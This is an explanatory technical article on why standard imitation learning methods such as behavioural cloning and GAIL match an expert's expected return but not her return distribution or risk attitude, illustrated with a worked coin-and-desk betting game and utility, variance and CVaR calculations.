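# Why standard imitation learning matches only expected return and leaves the expert's risk attitude unrecovered

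## What are imitation learning, returns and risk attitude?

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the imitator, learns how to act from recordings of an expert, which can be a person or another program. It suits tasks that are easier to demonstrate than to describe, such as driving. Its standard theory guarantees that a well-trained imitator will earn about as much as the expert on average. The guarantee does not cover how results spread around that average, so an imitator can match the expert's average and still run risks that the expert would refuse. In *Imitation Learning as Return Distribution Matching*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) attribute this gap to the quantity that standard methods match, which captures expected return but not other features of the results, such as their variance.

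In *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era*, Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025) date the oldest imitation learning method to the late 1980s and list robotics, driving, video games, healthcare and text generation among the field's uses.

### States, trajectories and returns

Most of the theory uses one mathematical model, the Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP has a set of states, a set of actions, a probability for each next state given the current state and action, and a numerical reward for each state-action pair. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. In the finite-horizon version, the process stops after a fixed number of steps, $H$.

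A three-step game illustrates this. It adapts an example from *Learning Utilities from Demonstrations in Markov Decision Processes*, a second paper by Lazzati and Metelli (2025), and adds probabilities. At step one, the player receives either 1,000 euros or nothing, depending on a fair coin toss. At step two, every player reaches the same state, which does not record the result of the toss, and chooses between a safe action and a risky one. At step three, the safe action pays 50 euros, and the risky one pays 150 euros or nothing with equal probability.

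A trajectory is the sequence of states visited and actions taken in one complete run of the game. The return $G$ is the sum of rewards along it, for instance 1,000 + 150 = 1,150. Because the game involves chance, the return is random. The return distribution gives the probability of each value the return can take, and the expected return is the mean of this distribution.

A policy is a rule for choosing actions. A Markovian policy uses only the current state (and, if needed, the step number), while a history-dependent policy may also use what happened earlier in the run. Suppose the expert takes the risky action when she has 1,000 euros in her pocket and the safe action when she has nothing. Her policy is history-dependent, because the desk looks the same in both cases. The recordings show her choosing the risky action in half of all runs, so an imitator with a Markovian policy also chooses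 it half the time, regardless of how much money it has.

The occupancy measure of a policy is how often it visits each state-action pair. In the finite-horizon setting, it is the probability $d_h(s,a)$ of being in state $s$ and taking action $a$ at step $h$. The expert and the imitator have identical occupancy measures but different return distributions. At step two, each has probability one half of being at the desk and taking the risky action, and their probabilities also match at every other step.

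| Return | Expert | Imitator |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1/8 |
| 50 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| 150 | 0 | 1/8 |
| 1,000 | 1/4 | 1/8 |
| 1,050 | 0 | 1/4 |
| 1,150 | 1/4 | 1/8 |
| Expected return | 562.5 | 562.5 |

The averages are equal because the occupancy measure determines the expected return in every MDP. But the imitator has a return of zero in one run out of eight, which never happens with the expert.

### Three ways to imitate

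Behavioural cloning (BC) is the plainest method. It takes in expert trajectories without rewards and treats each recorded state as a question to which the expert's action is the answer. Training then adjusts the policy until it gives those answers high probability. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, write the objective, in its most common form, as

$$\hat\pi=\arg\min_{\pi}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\log\frac{1}{\pi_h(a_h^i\mid s_h^i)},$$

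where $i$ runs over the $n$ recorded trajectories. Developers train language models on the same loss. Out comes a policy, and the imitator never has to touch the environment during training. The well-known weakness is compounding error: a small slip early in a run can carry the imitator into states that the expert never visited, where the recordings offer no guidance. Foster and colleagues judge success by the expert's expected reward minus the imitator's. By that yardstick the imitator in the table is perfect, and it is also what BC produces in the desk game when the policy sees only the current state and the recordings are plentiful.

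Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) tries to infer the reward behind observed behaviour, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward and searches for a policy that collects a lot of it. The central difficulty, which Ng and Russell (2000) encountered in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, is that many different rewards make the same behaviour optimal. For example, a reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, showed that an imitator does not need to resolve this ambiguity. Their method uses expert trajectories, an environment for practice and a list of features of each state, such as whether a car has just hit another or is in the middle lane. They assume that the expert's reward is a weighted sum of these features, with unknown weights. Each round finds the weights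 under which the expert outscores every policy found so far by the widest margin, then trains a new policy to maximise the resulting reward. The algorithm stops once the margin falls to a chosen tolerance $\epsilon$.

The algorithm outputs a set of policies, which the designer can combine into a mixture by making a weighted random choice of one policy at the start of each run and following it throughout. With suitable weights, the mixture's expected return is within $\epsilon$ of the expert's for every reward that the features allow, even though, as Abbeel and Ng stress, the algorithm may never recover the true reward. The guarantee covers only averages, so no single run of the mixture has to resemble one of the expert's.

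Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL) drops the explicit search for a reward. Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, proved that IRL followed by reinforcement learning, with no restriction or penalty on the reward, ends at a policy with exactly the expert's occupancy measure. So they set out to match the occupancy measure directly. They use a discounted version,

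$$\rho_\pi(s,a)=\pi(a\mid s)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,P(s_t=s\mid\pi),$$

which adds up visits over an endless run and gives later ones less weight through the factor $\gamma$. GAIL takes in expert trajectories and needs an environment in which the imitator can act. In each round the imitator generates fresh trajectories with its current policy. A classifier then trains on state-action pairs from both sources and learns to estimate the probability that a pair came from the imitator. Finally the policy takes a small step towards the pairs that the classifier attributes to the expert. Training has succeeded when the classifier can do no better than guess.

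GAIL minimises the Jensen–Shannon divergence (a measure of how far apart two distributions are) between the two occupancy measures, with an optional bonus for randomness in the policy. This is still the standard account, and *Matching Multiple Experts* (2026) restates it. On a simulated humanoid body, BC never exceeded 60 per cent of the expert's performance, while GAIL equalled the expert with every amount of data that Ho and Ermon tried. In the desk game, though, the classifier cannot tell the expert from the imitator, because both produce every state-action pair equally often.

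### Risk attitude

An agent's risk attitude is how it ranks return distributions based on more than their averages. For example, a player who has nothing so far might choose between a sure 50 and a gamble with an even chance of 150 or 0. The gamble has a mean of 75, so a player who cares only about the mean always takes it. Many sensible people would take the sure 50 instead.

Variance is the familiar measure of what puts them off. Both outcomes of the gamble lie 75 away from the mean, so its variance is $75^2 = 5{,}625$, against zero for the sure sum. Variance counts a lucky surprise as heavily as an unlucky one, however. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) looks only at the bad end: it is the average of the worst fraction $\alpha$ of returns, or

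$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha=\frac{1}{\alpha}\int_0^\alpha F^{-1}(u)\,du,$$

where $F^{-1}(u)$ is the return below which a share $u$ of the probability lies. For the gamble at $\alpha = 0.5$, the worst half of outcomes is all zeros and the CVaR is 0. At $\alpha = 0.75$ the average takes in some of the wins and comes to exactly 50, level with the sure sum, and at $\alpha = 1$ it is simply the mean, 75. How bad the gamble looks therefore depends on how much of the distribution counts as the tail.

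Economists usually describe risk attitude with a utility function $U$, an increasing function of total return $G$. The agent chooses the policy that maximises the expectation of $U(G)$. If $U(G)=\sqrt{G}$, the sure 50 has a utility of about 7.07, and the gamble has an expected utility of $\tfrac12\sqrt{150}\approx 6.12$. A sure return of 37.5 has the same utility as the gamble, so 37.5 is the gamble's certainty equivalent. Since this is less than 50, the agent takes the safe action.

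If the same player already has 1,000 euros, the answer changes. The gamble now leads to 1,150 or 1,000, with a certainty equivalent of about 1,073.7. That is about 73.7 more than the player already holds, so the gamble is worth more than 50. A single square-root curve thus produces the expert's entire policy in the desk game, including its dependence on history. Lazzati and Metelli expect most people to choose this way, a pattern economists call decreasing risk aversion.

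By the expert's utility curve, her return distribution has a certainty equivalent of about 397 and the imitator's has one of about 384, although the means are equal. The imitator's returns are worth less to her even though their variance is slightly lower (roughly 253,000 against 265,000). Her variance is higher because she gambles only when she already has the windfall. Matching the variance as well as the mean would therefore not guarantee matching what she cares about.

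The shape of the utility curve determines the player's risk attitude. A linear utility means risk neutrality, so the certainty equivalent equals the mean, which is 75 for this gamble. A concave utility, which flattens as returns grow, means risk aversion, because each extra euro adds less utility than the one before. A convex utility, which steepens, means risk seeking. With $U(G)=G^2$, for example, the gamble is worth as much as a sure 106. A player whose utility is only slightly concave still gambles. Among power curves $G^p$, only those with $p$ below about 0.63 lead a player who starts with nothing to take the sure 50. When returns are certain, the shape of the curve makes no difference, because every increasing utility favours the largest return.

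The utility function is a convenient way to represent risk attitude, but philosophers and economists have disagreed about it for decades. In *The Economics and Philosophy of Risk*, Stefánsson presents the case for it, which rests on a theorem by von Neumann and Morgenstern. If an agent's preferences between gambles obey a few consistency conditions, some utility function represents them, and it is unique apart from its zero point and its unit. He also reviews the objection that two people may both value money linearly and agree on the odds, yet one accepts an even bet to win or lose £100 and the other refuses it, because one enjoys gambling and the other detests it. Curving the second person's utility function to fit her refusal would misdescribe how she values money.

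Economists have traditionally replied that utility only has to represent choices. That reply is mostly adequate for an imitator, whose job is to reproduce choices, but it is weaker when the stakes change. Stefánsson reports the economist Matthew Rabin's result that an expected-utility maximiser who refuses an even bet to win $105 or lose $100 at every level of wealth must also refuse an even bet to lose $2,000 or win any sum, however large. Hardly anyone is that risk-averse, so a utility curve fitted to small gambles can be badly wrong about large ones.

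### Attitude, skill and beliefs

An expert's returns depend on skill as well as risk attitude, and a lack of skill can look like a willingness to take risks. Suppose a cautious player who has no money means to take the safe action but hits the wrong button one time in ten. She ends up with 0 in 5 per cent of runs and with 150 in another 5 per cent. Someone who saw only her returns might conclude that she sometimes likes to gamble, even though she would undo each of those choices if she could. Abbeel and Ng allow for such errors by assuming only that the expert is "trying (without necessarily succeeding)" to maximise a reward.

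Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis try to filter out errors in the recordings with a variant of BC. It first trains a policy on all the recordings, then gives less weight to recorded actions that are improbable under this policy, and trains again. This makes sense for accidental errors, but it would also filter out a gamble that the expert takes rarely and on purpose, because an action's probability doesn't show whether it was intended.

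Beliefs also matter, because an agent acts on the odds as it sees them. Stefánsson contrasts a roulette player, who knows that a single number comes up once in 37 spins, with someone betting on a football match, who has to judge how likely a hot-headed midfielder is to get sent off. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) explains that expected utility theory uses a utility function for the consequences and a separate probability function for the chances. Behaviour shows only their joint effect. A risk-neutral player who wrongly thinks that the gamble pays off 30 per cent of the time expects 45 from it and takes the sure 50. If she has no other money, her choice at the desk is the same as that of the square-root player who knows the true odds.

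With 1,000 euros each, the square-root player now gambles, but the misinformed one still declines because her estimate of 45 has not changed. We can tell them apart from a recording only if it covers both situations and shows how much money the player has.

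## Why does matching visited states and actions fix only the average return?

A return is a sum of rewards, and the average of a sum equals the sum of the averages, even when the rewards depend on one another. Standard imitation learning can therefore match the expert's average return by matching how often she visits each state-action pair, without tracking which visits occur together in one run. Her risk attitude shows in those combinations, so this matching can miss it.

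### Expected return as a weighted sum

Let $J_r(\pi)$ be the expected return of policy $\pi$ under the reward $r$. At step $h$ the agent is in state $s$ and takes action $a$ with probability $d_h(s,a)$, which is the occupancy measure, and it then earns $r_h(s,a)$. Taking the average one step at a time gives

$$J_r(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{h=1}^{H} r_h(s_h,a_h)\Big]=\sum_{h=1}^{H}\mathbb{E}\big[r_h(s_h,a_h)\big]=\sum_{h=1}^{H}\sum_{s,a} d_h(s,a)\,r_h(s,a).$$

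The formula does not use the probability of a whole trajectory, so it holds for policies with memory as well as for Markovian ones. Laroche, Tachet des Combes and Buckman (2022), in *Non-Markovian policies occupancy measures*, prove the discounted version for every policy that has an expected return.

In a version of the desk game where the coin toss pays 100 euros instead of 1,000, the expert still takes the sure 50 when she has nothing and gambles when she has the windfall. Across all runs, the coin pays 100 half the time, the safe action pays 50 half the time, and the gamble pays 150 a quarter of the time. Her average return is $50 + 25 + 37.5 = 112.5$. Any player who produces these three frequencies earns the same average, however the player's choice depends on the coin.

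### From an unknown reward to a worst case

Recordings usually show states and actions but no rewards, so the imitator cannot compute the expert's $J_r$ and aim for it. Abbeel and Ng got around this with their assumption that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, $r(s)=w\cdot\phi(s)$. By linearity, the expected return is then $w\cdot\mu(\pi)$, where

$$\mu(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\phi(s_t)\Big]$$

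is the discounted total of each feature that the policy collects on average. If the imitator's totals lie within $\epsilon$ of the expert's, then

$$|w\cdot\mu(\pi)-w\cdot\mu(\pi_E)|\le\|w\|_2\,\|\mu(\pi)-\mu(\pi_E)\|_2\le\epsilon$$

for every weight vector of length at most one. The unknown weights have dropped out of the bound, so it covers the least favourable weights along with the true ones. It is also cheap in data: the number of demonstrations that suffices grows only slightly faster than the number of features. And if the features miss part of the true reward, the imitator's shortfall grows in proportion to the largest error they make in any state.

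Lazzati and Metelli state the same idea without features, as a worst case over all rewards between 0 and 1:

$$\min_\pi\;\max_{r}\;\big|J_r(\pi_E)-J_r(\pi)\big|.$$

Suppose an opponent sees both policies and picks the reward, between 0 and 1 for each state-action pair at each step, that maximizes the gap between the expert's expected return and the imitator's. Expected return is linear in the occupancy measure, so the gap is the sum of $\big(d^E_h(s,a)-d_h(s,a)\big)\,r_h(s,a)$ over all steps and pairs. The opponent maximizes it by setting the reward to 1 for each pair that the expert visits more often than the imitator at that step, and to 0 for every other pair. The gap is then half the sum of the absolute differences between the two occupancy measures, so it is zero only if they agree everywhere. Guarding against every possible reward therefore means matching the occupancy measure.

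Ho and Ermon reach GAIL from here in two moves. They work with costs $c(s,a)$, which the agent wants to keep low, and first remove the limit on their size. An opponent without limits can inflate the smallest mismatch into an enormous one, so only exact matching survives. That is a poor target when recordings are finite. In a large environment most state-action pairs never appear in the data, and exact matching would forbid the imitator from ever visiting them. Their second move is to charge the opponent a penalty $\psi(c)$ for the cost function it picks:

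$$\max_c\Big\{\sum_{s,a}\big(\rho_\pi(s,a)-\rho_E(s,a)\big)\,c(s,a)-\psi(c)\Big\}=\psi^*(\rho_\pi-\rho_E).$$

The function $\psi^*$, the convex conjugate of $\psi$, measures how far apart the two discounted occupancy measures are, and each choice of penalty yields a different algorithm. A penalty that rules out all costs except Abbeel and Ng's weighted sums gives back the distance between feature totals. GAIL's penalty is light on costs that are well below zero on the expert's own state-action pairs and heavy on costs that approach zero there. With that choice the opponent's problem becomes

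$$\max_{D}\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[\log D(s,a)\big]+\mathbb{E}_{\pi_E}\big[\log(1-D(s,a))\big],$$

which is the training objective of GAIL's classifier, $D$. The best possible classifier outputs $\rho_\pi/(\rho_\pi+\rho_E)$. Substituting this into the objective gives the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two occupancy measures, up to a constant.

Every penalty leads to a comparison of occupancy measures, because the opponent can only score individual state-action pairs. Replacing the Jensen–Shannon divergence with another distance changes how training behaves, but the objective still depends on the policy only through its occupancy measure. The same is true of GAIL's optional bonus for randomness, as Ho and Ermon prove for stationary policies, which apply the same rule at every step.

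### Behavioural cloning reaches the same target

BC never compares occupancy measures. It only predicts actions. With unlimited recordings, though, its average loss per trajectory is

$$\sum_{h=1}^{H}\sum_s d^E_h(s)\sum_a \frac{d^E_h(s,a)}{d^E_h(s)}\,\log\frac{1}{\pi_h(a\mid s)},$$

where $d^E_h(s)$ is the probability that the expert is in state $s$ at step $h$. If the policy model is flexible enough, training can minimise the inner sum separately for each state and step. The minimum of such a sum lies where the predicted probabilities equal the real frequencies:

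$$\hat\pi_h(a\mid s)=\frac{d^E_h(s,a)}{d^E_h(s)}.$$

This policy reproduces the expert's occupancy measure. Both agents start from the same distribution over states. At step one, multiplying the probability of each state by $\hat\pi_1(a\mid s)$ gives $d^E_1(s,a)$. The next state depends only on the current state and action, so the two agents also have the same state distribution at step two, and the argument repeats until the last step. BC and GAIL therefore both aim to match the expert's occupancy measure, but use different methods.

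If the expert uses her memory, the formula averages her behaviour over all the histories that lead to a state. Foster and colleagues exclude this case from their main analysis by assuming that the set of candidate policies contains the expert's own. This assumption fails for the expert at the desk if every candidate is Markovian. Laroche and colleagues prove that for any policy there is a Markovian policy with the same occupancy measure, in both finite and infinite state spaces, under a technical condition that always holds when there is discounting.

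They also stress that the trajectories can differ, and illustrate this with an environment that has a single state and two actions, continue and stop. The original policy continues exactly $n$ times and then stops. Suppose that each continuation pays one euro, that there is no discounting and that $n=9$. The original policy earns nine euros every time. The memoryless policy with the same occupancy measure stops with probability one tenth at every opportunity. It also earns nine euros on average, but with a standard deviation of about 9.5, and in one run out of ten it stops at once and earns nothing. (A policy that can see the step number would copy this particular original perfectly.)

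Discounted GAIL gives early visits more weight, while ordinary BC counts every recorded visit equally. If a stationary policy has to average over an expert's changing behaviour, the two methods may therefore use different weights. Their targets coincide exactly when both methods work step by step, as in the derivation above.

Lazzati and Metelli compared behavioral cloning (BC) with MIMIC-MD, a method that matches occupancy measures and knows the transition probabilities. They tested both on 50 random MDPs with two states, two actions and five steps, each with a history-dependent expert. They measured error as the Wasserstein distance between the expert's return distribution and the imitator's, which is the area between the two cumulative curves. With 20 trajectories, the average error was 0.099 for BC and 0.127 for MIMIC-MD. Both then levelled off at nearly the same value, with errors of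 0.069 and 0.070 at 1,000 trajectories and 0.068 for both at 10,000. When the experts were Markovian, the errors kept shrinking towards zero, so a shortage of data does not explain the plateau.

### How the variance escapes

The variance of a sum has more parts than its average:

$$\mathrm{Var}(G)=\sum_{h=1}^{H}\mathrm{Var}(r_h)+2\sum_{h<k}\mathrm{Cov}(r_h,r_k).$$

The occupancy measure fixes each $\mathrm{Var}(r_h)$, because the variance of the reward at one step depends only on how often each state-action pair occurs at that step. It does not fix the covariances. $\mathrm{Cov}(r_h,r_k)$ depends on the probability that the agent visits one particular pair at step $h$ and another at step $k$ *in the same run*, and this probability can differ between two policies with the same occupancy measure. In a 100-step task, occupancy matching fixes the 100 variances in the formula but not the 4,950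 covariances.

*Risk-Averse Trust Region Optimization for Reward-Volatility Reduction* (Bisi, Sabbioni and colleagues, 2019), which has finance in mind, defines reward volatility, $\nu^2$, as the variance of single-step rewards under the occupancy measure, and notes that the variance of the return has no such expression. The two quantities differ because of correlations between rewards at different times. A bank that watches its trading profit daily has good reason to control volatility, and an imitator that matches the occupancy measure copies it exactly. More generally, an expert's risk aversion causes trouble for BC and GAIL when it concerns the total return. If she instead dislikes bad single steps, however they add up, they can still imitate her because her dislike amounts to a different reward on state-action pairs.

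Bisi and colleagues also prove that $\mathrm{Var}(G)\le\nu^2/(1-\gamma)^2$. Since the expert and the imitator share the same $\nu^2$, this limits the variance of the imitator's returns, but only loosely. An agent reaches the bound if it draws one reward at the start and receives that same reward at every step. If the rewards are instead independent from step to step and $\gamma=0.99$, the variance is about 200 times smaller. A cautious expert's returns could therefore have a variance near this smaller value while her imitator's variance is near the bound.

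### The desk game in full

In the version of the desk game with the 100-euro windfall, the expert's utility is again the square root of her total. With nothing in her pocket, she still plays safe. With 100 euros, she gambles, because the safe action takes her to 150, a utility of about 12.25, while the gamble takes her to 250 or leaves her at 100, an average utility of about 12.91.

The imitator, which cannot see the windfall, again gambles half the time whether it is rich or poor. A third player does the opposite of the expert, gambling when she has nothing and playing safe when she has 100. She also gambles in half of all runs, so all three players have the same occupancy measure.

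| | Expert | Imitator | Opposite player |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of 0 | 0 | 1/8 | 1/4 |
| Probability of 50 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 0 |
| Probability of 100 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 0 |
| Probability of 150 | 0 | 3/8 | 3/4 |
| Probability of 250 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 0 |
| Expected return | 112.5 | 112.5 | 112.5 |
| Variance | 6,719 | 5,469 | 4,219 |
| CVaR at one quarter | 50 | 25 | 0 |
| Certainty equivalent | 99.8 | 91.9 | 84.4 |

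The expert never ends below 50 euros. The imitator ends with nothing one time in eight, and the opposite player one time in four. In the worst quarter of runs, the expert averages 50 euros, the imitator 25 and the opposite player 0. By the expert's utility, switching from her policy to the imitator's is as bad as losing about eight euros for certain.

The variances give the opposite ranking, as they did with the larger windfall. For all three players, the coin has a variance of 2,500 and the payout at the desk has a variance of 2,968.75. The imitator's choice doesn't depend on the coin, so its total variance is the sum of the two, 5,468.75. The expert makes the choice with the higher average payout after a good coin toss. This creates a covariance of 625 between the coin and the payout, which counts twice and raises her variance by 1,250. The opposite player has a covariance of $-625$, which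 lowers the variance by the same amount. An engineer who checked only the mean and the variance would rank the three policies in the reverse of the expert's order and would mistake the imitator for a more cautious copy of her.

Let $q_0$ be the probability of gambling with nothing and $q_{100}$ the probability of gambling with the windfall. The occupancy measure fixes their sum, which is 1 for all three players. The covariance is $625\,(q_{100}-q_0)$, and the chance of ending with nothing is $q_0/4$. Both probabilities can be estimated from recordings of the desk game, because each trajectory shows the coin toss as well as the choice, but matching step by step keeps only their average.

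Laroche and colleagues prove that, in general, any trajectory the original policy can produce also has a positive probability under its Markovian counterpart, which accounts for part of this pattern. The converse does not hold. Here, the imitator can do everything the expert does, but it can also lose the toss, gamble and end up with nothing, which the expert never would.

Taking the worst case over a larger set of rewards would not reveal the difference between the three players. They have the same occupancy measure, so every reward on state-action pairs gives them the same expected return, while the expert values them at 99.8, 91.9 and 84.4. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) proves a general version of this: no reward on state-action pairs ranks all policies the same way as a curved utility of the total return. In the desk game, winning the gamble instead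 of losing it adds about 12.2 units of utility for a player who has nothing and about 5.8 for one who has 100. A reward attached to the winning state can't reproduce this because it adds the same amount in both cases.

Another policy without memory would serve the expert better than the imitator does. A player who always takes the safe action ends with 50 or 150 euros, each half the time. The average is 100, lower than the expert's, but the certainty equivalent is about 93.3, against the imitator's 91.9. If the expert had to hand this game to an agent that could not see the money, she would therefore prefer one that always played safe to one that matched her frequencies.

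The argument so far assumes a perfect match, but real imitators match only approximately. Small errors may matter much more in the tail than on average, because a loss that averages $\delta$ over all runs can fall entirely within the worst fraction $\alpha$ of them, where it averages $\delta/\alpha$. *Risk-Sensitive Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Lacotte, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2018) proves that when the occupancy measures of expert and imitator lie within a Wasserstein distance of $\delta$, the gap between their CVaRs can still reach at least $\delta/\alpha$ in the least favourable environment. For the worst 5 per cent of runs, that is 20 times the original mismatch. The gap may be much smaller in a typical task.

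### A gap that no Markovian policy can close

BC and GAIL choose one particular Markovian policy, but Lazzati and Metelli prove that sometimes no Markovian policy can match the expert's return distribution. In their example, step two gives a reward of 1 or 0 with equal probability. Step three always starts in the same state, where one action gives a reward of 1 and the other gives 0. The expert takes the action that gives 0 if she has already received 1, and the action that gives 1 if she has not, so her return is always 1.

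A Markovian policy can only choose a single probability, $q$, of taking the action that pays nothing. Its return is then 0 with probability $q/2$, 1 with probability $1/2$ and 2 with probability $(1-q)/2$. The expert's cumulative curve jumps from 0 to 1 at a return of 1. Between 0 and 1 the two curves lie $q/2$ apart, and between 1 and 2 they lie $(1-q)/2$ apart. The area between them is

$$\frac{q}{2}+\frac{1-q}{2}=\frac12,$$

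so every Markovian policy is at a Wasserstein distance of exactly 0.5, whatever $q$ is.

After a lucky coin toss, though, this expert turns down a reward she could take without giving anything up. No agent with an increasing utility would do this, however cautious. With $q=0$, the imitator earns 1 or 2, never less than the expert, but is still at distance 0.5 from her because the Wasserstein distance treats better outcomes the same as worse ones. The example shows a limit on what Markovian policies can express, not how a sensibly cautious agent would behave.

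Her behaviour makes sense for somebody who wants as little variance as possible. Mannor and Tsitsiklis (2011), in *Mean-Variance Optimization in Markov Decision Processes*, used nearly the same construction, with the added option of declining to play. If the variance has to be zero, a policy that sees only the state and the time must decline and earn nothing, while a policy that also sees the running total can earn 1 every time. They warn that goals based on mean and variance can have counterintuitive results, since a decision maker who does unexpectedly well early may then seek losses to bring the total back towards the mean.

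The limit does not depend on odd preferences, however. In the desk game the expert maximises an ordinary utility function and never turns down free money. Let an imitator gamble with any probability $q$, regardless of what it holds. Between 0 and 100 euros its cumulative curve lies $q/4$ from the expert's, between 100 and 150 euros the gap is $1/4$, and between 150 and 250 euros it is $(1-q)/4$. The area is

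$$100\cdot\frac{q}{4}+50\cdot\frac14+100\cdot\frac{1-q}{4}=37.5,$$

and again $q$ cancels. Every Markovian policy is exactly 37.5 euros away from a perfectly reasonable expert, and more recordings or a better classifier cannot bring it closer. If the state at the desk showed how much money the player had, BC would recover her policy exactly.

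## Do expert demonstrations carry the expert's risk attitude?

The recordings of the desk game show the expert's risk attitude, because she gambles when she has money in her pocket and plays safe when she doesn't. Some researchers expect human demonstrations in general to resemble hers. Standard imitation learning assumes that experts maximise expected return and follow Markovian policies. In *What Matters when Modeling Human Behavior using Imitation Learning?*, Muni, Derman and colleagues (2025) object that both assumptions conflict with behavioural economics, which finds that people are sensitive to risk and base decisions on past experience. According to Lazzati and Metelli, risk attitude shows in demonstrations because a risk-sensitive person in a random environment adjusts her actions to the reward she has collected so far.

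If this is right, ordinary trajectories show the risk attitude of whoever produced them. The argument assumes that people care about more than average return, that the environment is random, and that the best action depends on past gains.

### People and risk

The first premise has strong support. In the 1979 paper that introduced prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky found that 80 per cent of respondents preferred a sure 3,000 Israeli pounds to an 80 per cent chance of 4,000, although the gamble has the higher mean. When the same sums were losses, 92 per cent chose the gamble. According to prospect theory, people judge outcomes as gains or losses relative to a reference point, and tend to avoid risk with gains and seek it with losses. *Inverse Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2017) builds on such models, so it treats people as "at once risk-averse and risk-seeking".

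One person can have several risk attitudes. Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz (2023), in *Markov Decision Processes with Risk-Sensitive Criteria*, expect most people to take a sure 50 over a 5 per cent chance of 1,000. But 72 per cent of Kahneman and Tversky's respondents preferred a one-in-a-thousand chance of 5,000 to a sure 5. Someone who has only seen a person buy insurance could badly mispredict whether she buys lottery tickets.

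In *Deal or No Deal?*, Post, van den Assem and colleagues (2008) studied contestants on a television game show with very large prizes. Contestants took more risk after good luck, and also after bad luck had dashed their hopes. Past results clearly affected their choices, but unlike them, the square-root player at the desk would become more cautious after bad luck.

A player can also be cautious without regard to past gains. If she resets her reference point after every payout, she sees the same choice at the desk however much she has already won.

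### Why the environment has to be random

Lazzati and Metelli prove that in a deterministic environment, every strictly increasing utility function has the same optimal policies, those with the largest return. CVaR and mean-variance criteria give the same optimal policies, because the best sequence of actions has the highest return and no variance. A recording of someone taking the shortest route through a familiar maze therefore doesn't show whether they seek or avoid risk.

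The proof assumes the expert knows the environment. If she has no map, her choice of corridor can show caution even though the maze never changes. A model of her behaviour would then have to treat the layout as uncertain.

Randomness alone is not enough, as a five-step game that Lazzati and Metelli put to 15 members of their lab illustrates. The game has four levels, Low, Medium, High and Top, and players start at Medium. At each step a player can do one of three things:

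- **Hold:** receive 0, 30, 100 or 500 euros, depending on the level, and stay there.
- **Cash in:** receive twice as much, with a one-in-five chance of dropping a level (a player at Low stays there).
- **Climb:** receive nothing, with a one-in-three chance of moving up a level (a player at Top stays there).

A choice carries information about risk attitude only where different increasing utilities favour different actions. At the last step a fall no longer reduces earnings, so everyone above Low who prefers more money to less should cash in, whatever their risk attitude. Lazzati and Metelli did not ask about that step.

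### How past gains enter the best policy

The usual way to solve an MDP is to work backwards from the last step, finding the action with the highest expected reward from each state onwards. This fails for a curved utility of total return, because the value of the next 100 euros depends on what the agent already has. Bäuerle and Rieder (2014) solved the problem by adding the missing number to the state. In the finite-horizon version that Lazzati and Metelli use, the construction works as follows:

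1. Replace each state $s$ with a pair $(s,y)$, where $y$ is the reward accumulated so far. It starts at zero.
2. When the agent takes action $a$ at step $h$, draw the next state as before and change $y$ to $y+r_h(s,a)$.
3. Pay no reward until the last step, then pay $U(y+r_H(s,a))$, the utility of the whole return.

The result is an ordinary MDP whose expected reward is the expected utility of the original return. Backward induction therefore works again:

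$$V_{H+1}(s,y)=U(y),\qquad V_h(s,y)=\max_a\sum_{s'}p_h(s'\mid s,a)\,V_{h+1}\big(s',\,y+r_h(s,a)\big).$$

The maximising action depends on the step, the state and $y$, so an agent in the original environment can follow this policy by keeping a running total. With discounting, it also needs the accumulated discount, which it can work out from the step number. *Risk-Sensitive Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes as Fully Observable Multivariate Utility Optimization* (2018) notes, in describing the result, that the agent needs nothing else from the past.

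Suppose a player in the five-step game is at High with two steps left and will cash in at the last one. Her utility is the logarithm of her total, which makes her more cautious than the square-root player. Holding now adds 300 euros to her total for certain. Cashing in now adds 400 with probability four fifths and 260 otherwise. Climbing adds 1,000 with probability one third and 200 otherwise.

| Money so far | Hold | Cash in | Climb |
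|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 367 | 342 |
| 1,000 | 300 | 371 | 423 |

The table gives the sure gain that she values as much as each option. She cashes in if she has nothing and climbs if she has 1,000 euros, switching somewhere between 130 and 200 euros. If she never reached High with more than 130 euros, her recordings would not show that her choice in this situation depends on how much she has. The square-root player climbs in both cases, so this situation would never reveal such a dependence in her policy.

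Ignoring the running total can noticeably lower expected utility. Lazzati and Metelli construct an example in which the best Markovian policy falls 0.5 short of the optimal expected utility, on a scale from 0 to 4. Their example uses a contrived utility curve that is nearly flat over the middle returns and then steep. In the desk game with the 100-euro windfall, a player with an ordinary square-root utility loses the equivalent of about 6.5 euros if she has to ignore how much she already holds.

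### CVaR and mean-variance

The same construction works for CVaR, for which Bäuerle and Ott (2011) showed that optimal policies may need the accumulated reward, as Lazzati and Metelli report. It is possible to write CVaR as

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(G)=\max_\eta\Big\{\eta-\frac1\alpha\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(\eta-G,\,0)\big]\Big\}.$$

For a fixed target $\eta$, maximising the bracketed expression means minimising the average shortfall below the target. This is an expected-utility problem with a kinked utility function, so planning over the augmented state solves it. An outer search then finds the best target.

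In the desk game with the 100-euro windfall, the best target for a player who maximises CVaR at level 0.8 is 150 euros. If she has nothing, the safe action leaves her 100 short, while the gamble leaves her 75 short on average, so she gambles. If she has 100 euros, the safe action takes her exactly to 150, so she plays safe. This is the policy of the "opposite player" from the comparison of occupancy measures. Its CVaR at this level is about 103, against 78 for the square-root expert's policy. Both players are risk-averse, yet they choose opposite actions in both situations, so gambling when poor is not by itself a sign of a taste for risk.

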